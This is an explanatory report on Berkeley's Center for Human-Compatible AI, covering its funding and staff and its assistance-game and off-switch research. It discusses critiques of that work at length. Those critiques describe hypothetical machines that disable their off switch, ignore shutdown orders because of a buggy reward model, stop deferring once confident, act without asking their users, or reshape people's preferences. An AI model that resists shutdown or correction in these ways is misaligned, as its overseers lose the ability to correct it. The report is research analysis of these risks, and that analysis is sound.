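# What Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI achieved: its research, its public influence and its alumni

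## What the center is and what its funders expected

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems doing what people want, and under people's control, as the systems become more capable. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, leads the center. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Berkeley announced the launch on August 29, 2016, with about $5.6 million from a single donor.

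*Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) gave the center's aim as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which people could still control even if the machines came to make better decisions than people do. Russell objected to the field's normal approach, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it as though it were exactly right. The center's alternative is a machine that treats human preferences as uncertain and human behavior as evidence about them.

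### Rewards, and where they come from

Russell usually illustrates the problem with the social media feed. Suppose a video site scores its recommendation program by minutes watched. This scoring rule is a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the program's job is to make that number as large as possible. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to do this by trial and error. The program tries recommendations, measures how many minutes people watch, and shifts towards the choices that led to more viewing, counting later minutes as well as immediate ones.

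Minutes are easy to count, but they only stand in for something harder to write down, such as whether viewers find the videos worth their time. A stand-in like this is a proxy reward. The better the program gets at raising it, the more the gap between the proxy and the real goal matters. (Russell also blames such feeds for pushing people towards extremes. That is a disputed empirical claim, and the example works without it.)

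One response is to learn the reward function instead of writing it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. But many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Someone who leaves a film running to the end may love it or may have fallen asleep. The method therefore needs assumptions about how people turn preferences into actions.

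In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people state their preferences more directly. In the common version, they compare two of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. AI companies use RLHF to train chatbots. The term "reward learning" covers RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning and related methods.

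Open Philanthropy, the launch donor, published a list of possible research topics with its grant. Inverse reinforcement learning came first, followed by objectives that depend on vague terms such as "health", the inconsistency of human values, and tradeoffs among people. The list did not include RLHF, and if the center influenced RLHF, it did so in a way that nobody described at the start.

### People

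Russell began the center with seven other professors. Three were at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both work on robotics, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. The center's first research scientist, Andrew Critch, accepted the post only in March 2018.

The figures usually given for the center's size were published in April 2022 but are best read as a count from 2020. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, about 30 other graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them PhD students) and a staff of 5. He had used the same sentence, word for word, in September 2020, and the 2022 version still describes the center's "first four years". The total also can't include the 8 new affiliates, 8 new graduate students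 and new postdoc since mid-2020 that he reports elsewhere in the 2022 document.

In September 2026, CHAI's staff list, *Our People*, had 10 faculty members, 3 staff, 6 researchers, 7 research fellows, 30 affiliates, 20 PhD students and a master's student. This count is also unreliable. One faculty entry still describes a move to Princeton in July 2018 as upcoming. Seven of the 20 PhD students started in 2020 or earlier, and some of them have probably left. The list has only three students who started in 2024 and one who started in 2025, so either the center is taking fewer students or nobody has added the new ones.

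The center is still running. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) announced a four-day meeting in June 2026 for about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers.

### What "produced by CHAI" can mean

Almost no one on that list belongs only to the center. CHAI is itself part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab. Dragan runs her own robotics group, and Abbeel worked at OpenAI during 2016–2017, the center's first year. Critch is a part-time research scientist who spends most of his time running a company. Russell's assistant works at the center but is an employee of a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

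The center shares students in the same way. Several have one supervisor inside the center and another outside it, and some have their own funding. CHAI mentions a US defense fellowship for one current student and a Cooperative AI fellowship for another. Affiliates have even looser ties to the center. They include philosophers, a sociologist, a former California Supreme Court justice and the author of a popular book on AI alignment, and nearly all of them earn their living elsewhere.

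This affects any count of results. Russell credited "CHAI researchers" with 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The accompanying publication list includes a paper by Halpern and a student at Cornell, another from a group at Arizona State University, and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a multiple-choice exam for language models that became one of the field's best-known benchmarks. That last paper has no CHAI faculty investigator among its authors, but the center lists its first author, Dan Hendrycks, as a former PhD student and two of its senior authors, the Berkeley professors Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, as affiliates. In the previous report to donors, in 2020, Russell explicitly left the Michigan and Cornell groups out of his list of specific outputs, so the two reports did not count the same groups' work.

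Academics routinely have several affiliations, and each institution lists the same paper, so none of this is improper. But a list of everything the center's members and friends did is a poor measure of what its money bought. The center's claim to credit is strongest when one of its own faculty supervised the work and the student was there because of the center, and weakest when the only link is an affiliate's name.

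Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a central figure in the center's early theory, started his PhD at Berkeley in 2013, three years before the center was founded. Dorsa Sadigh, now on the alumni list, was a doctoral student from 2012 to 2017 and overlapped with the center for about a year.

### The money

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the center's largest known funder. It made three grants directly to Berkeley for CHAI and several more to BERI, which hires people and pays expenses on the center's behalf.

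| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the center |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time help for CHAI |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers to work with CHAI |
| 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | More engineering and other support |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Graduate student and postdoc research |
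| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Expanded research and student training |
| Raised in May 2025 | BERI | $1,050,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

The direct grants come to about $17.7 million, and the BERI grants in the table bring the total to about $20.1 million. The total is rough because the 2017 award, described in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, also included core support for BERI itself, and because the table omits another award, from February 2022, whose size is unclear.

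The smaller grants paid for things the center found hard to buy through a university. Open Philanthropy paid for engineers because, after talking to professors and students, it thought CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which reproduces the funder's text, records the follow-up grant that continued to fund those hires. Open Philanthropy's $200,000 supplement went to students and postdocs.

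Russell had much less money from other sources in 2016. Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. These grants supported his own research and his students, and he had already committed most of the money or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result because it thought the competition was too stiff and the decision too far off.

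Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. The launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year. The 2021 grant, which Open Philanthropy made so that CHAI could expand its research and training, averaged $2.4 million. At the 2021 rate, other donors would have had to give nearly twice as much as Open Philanthropy, the main donor, for the center to reach $7 million a year.

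The 2021 grant was due to run out in early 2026. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving renewed it or what funds the center now. Russell wrote in 2022 that the center relied mainly on gifts from organizations and individuals, so some donations may never have appeared in a public database. The latest traceable funding is a grant for summer interns and their computing. Open Philanthropy first set it at $500,000 and, according to Longterm Wiki, more than doubled it in May 2025, but it would not be enough to support a faculty center.

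### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding the center in 2016, which makes the center easier to judge than most academic projects. It hoped that researchers curious about AI safety would find it easier to learn about the subject, and that more of them would end up working on it. It also hoped that people already in the field would have more time for it and do better work, and that a well-funded center at a major university would give the subject a secure place within mainstream AI. It was relying partly on an impression, from its unfinished historical study, that philanthropists who succeeded in building new fields very often paid for academic centers.

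The funder was also betting on Russell. It knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it thought he was a good communicator with a good reputation. He would not have announced a center of this kind without substantial new money, and the funder knew of no other likely source.

These reasons depend little on the center's own theory. Russell wanted to rebuild the foundations of AI, while the funder wanted more people, more time and more respectability for a young field. The center could fail to rebuild those foundations and still be a good grant, if its students went on to do useful work of a quite different kind. It could also produce an elegant theory but bring nobody new into the field.

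The funder set no targets for any of the three hopes and recorded no baseline, such as how many people worked on AI safety in 2016. It did record one forecast, a 50% chance that two years later the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's technical advisors considered reasonably good. The reputation condition was a low bar, since one favorable opinion was enough. The spending condition was harder, because the launch grant, spent evenly, would have covered only a little over half of the $2 million.

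The forecast was due in August 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up gives no result, and no public score is known. The larger 2021 grant is indirect evidence that the funder was satisfied with the center's reputation by then, though a funder that renews its own grant is hardly an independent judge of it. The grant also doesn't show what the center spent in 2018.

A good score would not have settled the main question, because the funder hoped for more AI safety researchers than there would have been without the center. That difference, the center's counterfactual impact, can be much smaller than its list of achievements suggests, because talented people who miss one opportunity often find another. Rohin Shah, for example, began a PhD at Berkeley in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year. The center gained the field a researcher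 if he would otherwise have stayed with program synthesis, but it gained the field much less if he would have found another safety group. According to his entry in CHAI's own list, he became convinced that safe AI mattered before he joined, but the entry doesn't show which he would have done.

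## Assistance games and the off-switch result

The center's signature idea comes from game theory. A machine and a person play a game in which both are scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The designer doesn't write a reward function for the machine, and the machine doesn't adopt one from watching people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) defined the game two months before the center's launch and called it CIRL, after the paper's title. Most later work calls it an assistance game.

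"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a machine that watches someone get coffee and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the machine the permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward. The second fault is harder to fix. The method assumes that people act as if no one were learning from them, but someone who makes coffee efficiently while a machine watches doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long.

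### The rules of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
- a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter, θ, that describes what the person wants, and a set of values it might have
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ
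- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a randomly chosen θ and starting state. The person sees both, but the machine sees only the state. At every step the players act, see each other's actions and earn the same reward, though the machine never observes that reward. The machine has a belief about θ, which is a probability for each possible value. When the person acts, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the values that made the action likely and lower the rest. This requires a model of how people with different wants behave, and most objections to the theory concern that model.

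The best solution is the pair of strategies that earns the most reward on average. The person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, even though the rules contain no bonus for either.

### Why it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors illustrate this with a game about making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. Then the machine makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

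Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who considers only the first move makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A machine that expects this behavior infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second.

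The same calculation shows when teaching is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while a mixed pair followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. The mixed pair is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). In the best joint strategy, the person makes a mixed pair throughout that range. A person who ignored the machine would choose it only when θ is 0.5.

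If a machine is designed on the assumption that its users act as though they were alone, users who understand the machine have a reason to act differently.

Watching a person act well doesn't always show a machine which goal the person has. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if there are two candidate goals, and every best action for the true goal is also a best action for the other, then seeing such an action can't make the machine certain of the true goal, even if the person is perfectly rational. If each goal has the same single best action, seeing it doesn't change the odds the machine gives each goal. To settle the question, the person has to take an action that isn't best for the true goal.

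Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also ran a simulation in which a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then drives itself. They drew 500 random reward functions and compared a simulated expert with a simulated teacher. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher visited both good areas and did better on every measure, including how much reward the robot later missed. But the teacher was a program that knew the robot's learning method, which real users don't know.

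### Solving the game

Finding the best pair of strategies is easier in an assistance game than in the general two-player problem, because only one player has private information and that information never changes. In the general problem, both players have private information and each must reason about what the other knows, so the computing time grows doubly exponentially in the worst case.

The trick is to imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.4, otherwise make one of each". The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator sees the resulting action and updates the probabilities for θ. This turns the two-player game into a problem with one planner who has incomplete information, a standard problem called a partially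 observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The machine therefore doesn't have to remember the whole history of the game, only the current state and its current belief about θ.

The remaining problem is still large, because the coordinator chooses among rules that assign an action to each possible value of θ. With 5 possible actions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the person already has full information. Their method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

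A faster algorithm doesn't solve the coordination problem, though. The best pair of strategies depends on both players having agreed to it beforehand, but nobody can program the person to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how two independent players would arrive at compatible strategies.

### The off-switch result

The same four researchers then used the framework to study why a capable machine would let anyone switch it off, a question that had worried people in AI safety for years. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily while it is running; in Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust a machine's reward so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent to being shut down.

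*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision. A machine could take an action whose value to a person is U. Only the person knows U. The machine can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the machine's belief, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, and waiting is at least as good as either acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

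Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the action when U is +10 and blocks it when U is −10. The person's knowledge is therefore worth 4 to the machine.

The argument works only if the switch carries information about U. If a storm would cut the power half the time regardless of U, waiting it out would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the machine would do better to protect its power supply. The machine must also be unsure of U. A machine that is certain U is +10 gains nothing from waiting, and loses something if the person might press the switch by mistake. A machine with a fixed, written objective is in the same position.

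### When people make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This falls below 2, the value of acting, only when e is more than 0.4, so the machine will wait even for a person who chooses wrongly almost 40% of the time.

If the machine is 99% sure that U is +10 rather than −10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, where e is the person's chance of error. The machine therefore stops deferring once e is more than 0.01. In general, when the stakes are the same on both sides, the machine waits as long as the person's chance of error is smaller than its own. This rule is sensible if the machine's confidence is justified, but the calculation uses only the machine's own estimate of its chance of error, so a badly mistaken machine that is 99% sure would stop deferring at the same point.

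Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving picture of human error, in which people slip mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because people tend to stop bad actions and allow good ones, and this gain grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is the loss it would expect if the overruling were random, like the storm. Their example of a negative Δ is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler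 an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, treats the problem as a standard game of incomplete information and drops this model of human error.

Designers can make the machine safer by making it very unsure, but this also makes it less useful. In the simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty made it defer more and accomplish less. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging, since more capable systems have more options.

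### Assistance compared with reward learning

The machine has a reason to wait only if it can still learn something. Standard reward learning, including RLHF, first estimates what people want and then trains a system to maximize that estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already analyzed a two-stage version of their game, in which the machine first learns and then acts alone. In the second stage, it does best by maximizing its average estimate of the reward. With the 60–40 belief from the example, it values the action at 2 and goes ahead. It may be as uncertain as before, but the uncertainty no longer affects what it does.

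Rohin Shah and colleagues made the case for assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). As Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, assistance combines learning about the reward and acting on it in a single strategy, so useful behavior such as asking questions and teaching emerges from the solution without anyone adding it. For example, a machine cooking for guests who may or may not eat meat can chop the onions while it waits to find out, ask about meat only if the answer would change the menu, and keep both dishes possible in the meantime. A system that does all its learning first has to guess or ask every question that might matter before it starts cooking.

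The single strategy is much harder to compute, since the machine has to plan around everything the person might later do or say. A two-stage system can still be corrected, because its makers can collect new judgments and retrain it, but the system itself has no reason to allow this. How much that matters depends on how well the system can resist retraining. If it can't resist at all, the simpler two-stage method may be good enough.

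### Obedience has a price

Researchers close to the center wrote some of the sharpest criticism of the off-switch result. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single decision with a long series of orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot treats the order as evidence about θ, then takes whichever action looks best.

Milli and her co-authors proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that infers what the person wants can do better than the person, which a robot that always obeys can never do. The best robot gradually learns which orders are mistakes, and in the end it follows an order only when the order is the best one. The deference in the off-switch game therefore fades with experience, even when everything goes well.

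They thought a robot should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't hand over control to a child who hits the wrong button. But they worried that the robot's model of what people care about could be wrong. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model left out some of them obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that simply followed orders. They concluded that designers should err on the side of including more features.

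They also proposed a way for the robot to check its model of what people can want. With some ways of estimating θ, the robot will follow a person's first order if any set of preferences would make the order sensible. If the robot finds that it often wouldn't have followed such orders, its model is probably too narrow. So the robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and keeps obeying if its model fails the check. In the simulation, this recovered much of the value that the robot with missing features had been losing, without making robots with complete models do worse.

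### A bug in the reward function

The check can detect a model that is missing something. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined models that are wrong rather than incomplete. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the same field, funded the work.

In Carey's main example, a machine chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the faulty machine values the risky path at 2 or 54. No belief about θ could make the safe path look better to it, so it takes the risky path every time and ignores orders. In 5% of all cases it loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however well the person plays.

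Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. The machine is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but the mistake is in something other than θ. The off-switch theorem still holds, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence, and this case doesn't meet that assumption.

A machine with hard-coded shutdown does better. The person orders the safe path, presses the button if the machine disobeys, and gets 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the machine can find a way around the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy machine shut down as well. Carey also tried to make the machine indifferent to shutdown, but it still avoided the button when doing so left it slightly better off, though not when it left it slightly worse off.

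Carey also had an answer to the trial period. Suppose the machine's software confuses a good action with a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it selects either. The machine will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the machine can never obey an order to shut down.

Every safety mechanism depends on some part of the system working, so the same dependence is not a defect in the theory. But the off-switch result holds only if the whole prior and the whole reward model are sound, whereas Carey would rather depend on a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought such a system could quite feasibly be described as an assistance game, so his objection does not refute the framework. However, people most need an off switch when the machine's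 model is broken, so the objection seriously weakens the off-switch result as a safety guarantee.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made a related argument, known as "fully updated deference", that became the standard objection to the center's program. If a machine defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, it does even better by learning what they know. Once it has learned all it can from watching them, it has no further reason to defer, even when they try to switch it off.

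In the off-switch game, the machine tolerates less human error as it becomes more certain. The machine that was 60% sure tolerated an error rate of up to 40%, and the one that was 99% sure tolerated up to 1%. At full certainty it tolerates none. The machine may also have reason to disable the switch before it is certain. If it can learn U in some other way without loss, disabling the switch, learning U and deciding for itself is worth 6, while waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. In their model the person's choice is the only source of information, and they wrote that with other sources the machine might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

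It seems right that a machine that has really learned what people want should sometimes refuse to be switched off. If it knows that its action is good and that the person is about to press the switch by accident, then stopping is not what the person wants. The same applies to the toddler in the car. But this reasoning doesn't help if the machine has become certain of something false.

Scott Alexander put the worry as a joke in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. People announce that they have finally built an AI that optimizes their preferences, and it plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain and could learn a great deal about colors, but it never considers that people might not want paperclips.

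Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends mostly on Carey's. If the true preferences are among those the machine considers, and it reads human behavior correctly, learning leads it to the right answer and the loss of deference does little harm. If either condition fails, the machine becomes confident in a wrong answer and stops deferring to people who try to correct it. The researchers behind CIRL hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can specify without mistakes what should count as evidence about human preferences, and the machine will not question that specification. The disagreement remains unresolved, and the off-switch theorem can't resolve it because it assumes the machine's model is correct.

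### When the machine knows more

In the original game the person knows everything the machine knows, and U besides. Garber and colleagues, whose co-authors include Russell, dropped that assumption and kept the rest, including a perfectly rational person. In their main example someone asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

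| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The overall average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person knows that any code they are asked about is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. The best joint strategy therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

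Garber and his co-authors found cases where, contrary to what one would expect, the assistant defers less to a better-informed person. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the person sees the whole number, the best strategy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. The extra information allows a better division of labor, which in this case involves less asking.

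If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always asking is again among the best strategies. When it can pass on only some of that, allowing one more message can move it from always asking to almost never asking.

Garber and his co-authors give two reasons to care when an assistant bypasses people, even if it does so only when this raises those people's own payoff. First, it is useful to know when machines have reasons to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what people care about, so a strategy that maximizes it can still be a bad one. The second reason seems to me too general to count for much, because it applies to every model with a payoff. The finding that stands is narrower and more useful: giving people more information or another channel does not reliably make the assistant more deferential.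 Garber and his co-authors leave open how often such cases arise in the real world.

### Misleading answers

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, returned to the case of a person who makes mistakes, using an example adapted from Russell. Rob, an assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises it to 40.5, because Alice would decline in the tenth of cases where the value is negative. This small gain disappears if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, whether because Rob mishears or because Alice isn't honest with herself.

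The arithmetic adds little to the original paper, which had allowed for human error, but Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. "The Off-Switch Game" compared its result to a well-known theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. That theorem assumes the decision-maker remains free to choose after hearing the information. Rob could therefore listen to Alice without deferring to her. If 2% of her answers mislead, Rob can ask, hear a "no", and calculate that the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, so it will book anyway.

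Neth agrees that Rob is behaving sensibly given what it believes, provided that its initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers are bad at writing down the right reward function and would no longer need to. But if deference depends on the machine's prior, they have to write down the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Neth also questions whether machines would value information. The theorem covers agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information, because it might be misled. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so real systems will approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will turn down free information in some situations. This problem is less troubling in practice,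 since a machine that updates almost correctly might still almost always defer. Neth answers that one failure could be irreversible, and that nobody has given a good reason to think failures would be rare.

### What the proof covers

The theorem covers one decision, with one rational person who knows everything relevant and a machine whose beliefs about that person are sound. It also assumes that asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and his co-authors credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results need this assumption. In the hotel example, Rob would book without asking if asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.5.

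The theory also treats people's preferences as fixed. Neth raises the possibility that Rob's proposal changes Alice's preferences, and that a machine might have a reason to make people easier to satisfy. An off switch would not protect against that, because people whose preferences have shifted may see no reason to press it.

Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues studied assistance games with several people in a paper that Shah described in the Alignment Newsletter. One person playing an assistance game has no reason to mislead the machine, but when the machine combines the wishes of several people, each of them can gain by exaggerating. If the machine acts far more often than people give demonstrations, then by a classic theorem about voting, no non-trivial method of combining their wishes is immune to this. People have more reason to be honest when they spend a long time on the demonstrations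 and care about the results, since a misleading demonstration then means giving up results they want.

Neth presented his criticism at one of the center's own workshops. He argues that "provably beneficial" AI in general faces a dilemma. A proof that relies on strong assumptions may not apply to the machines people build, while one that relies on weaker assumptions applies to more machines but proves very little. He doesn't reject the broader idea that people should teach machines what they want as they go along, and none of the other objections refutes it either.

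The theory made precise what had been vague, namely how a machine can have a reason of its own to accept correction. The machine must be uncertain about what people want and confident that their choices reveal it, and without both it no longer has that reason. But the theory doesn't provide a machine that reasons this way. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility.

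## Attempts to make assistance games work at scale

To build a machine that behaves as the theory prescribes, programmers have to solve the game, at least roughly, and give the machine a usable model of the person. For most of the center's first decade, researchers managed this only in toy problems.

A chess program looks ahead through board positions, but an assistant must also look ahead through its own beliefs about what the person wants, which change whenever the person acts. Before acting, the assistant has to work out how the person would respond under each possible goal, how each response would change its beliefs, and what it should do next in each case. The number of cases multiplies with every further step. The person's responses may also depend on what they expect the assistant to learn from them.

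### Faster algorithms and better models of people

Malik and colleagues illustrated their faster algorithm with a cooking example. A person and a robot have bread, meat and tomatoes, and the person wants either a sandwich or soup but can't tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one ingredient or nothing, so each has four options. A rule for the person picks one of these four actions for each of the two recipes, which gives 16 possible rules. Pairing each rule with each of the robot's four actions gives 64 combinations to compare.

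The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game. When it reaches a given step, it has already planned the robot's reply to anything the person might do, so it can calculate the person's best action for each recipe and discard every rule that assigns a different one. It then has to compare only the robot's four actions, however many recipes there are. For people who make mistakes, the algorithm replaces the single best action with a probability for each action. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions.

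Malik and colleagues' algorithm computed exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster than before. In the larger games it could solve, the simulated person taught the robot, as the theory predicts. However, the algorithm still has to keep track of every possible goal, and the robot's possible plans still multiply with each step.

Jaime Fisac, one of Malik's co-authors, also led a project with Griffiths and Dragan that took its model of the person from cognitive science. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2020), the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets them on that assumption. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier experiments on assistance games used small two-dimensional grids, around ten possible goals or fewer, and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons.

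*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) showed how much can go wrong with a machine's model of a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Both cooks know the goal, so this isn't an assistance game, but that makes it a clean test of whether a machine can work with a human partner. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents. Others learned by playing with a program that imitated recorded human play.

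The agents trained without human data did very well with each other. When paired with the imitation of a human, they did much worse than the agents that had trained with it. They also did worse with real people, though by a smaller margin. An agent that practices with itself can settle on conventions that no person shares. The "best pair of strategies" in an assistance game carries the same risk, because one of the two strategies belongs to an imaginary person.

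### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and his co-authors, including Russell and Dragan, moved to a much larger game. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each of the world's 1,100 locations can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. The players choose from more than 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The players earn a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose a point for each mistake. The researchers took the houses from an existing collection that people had built in Minecraft, and kept some aside for testing.

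The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes successful actions more likely without planning ahead. The resulting assistant built none of the house, and the simulated person needed 203 actions, versus 200 when working alone. Early in training, almost any block the assistant places is wrong and loses a point, so it learns to do nothing.

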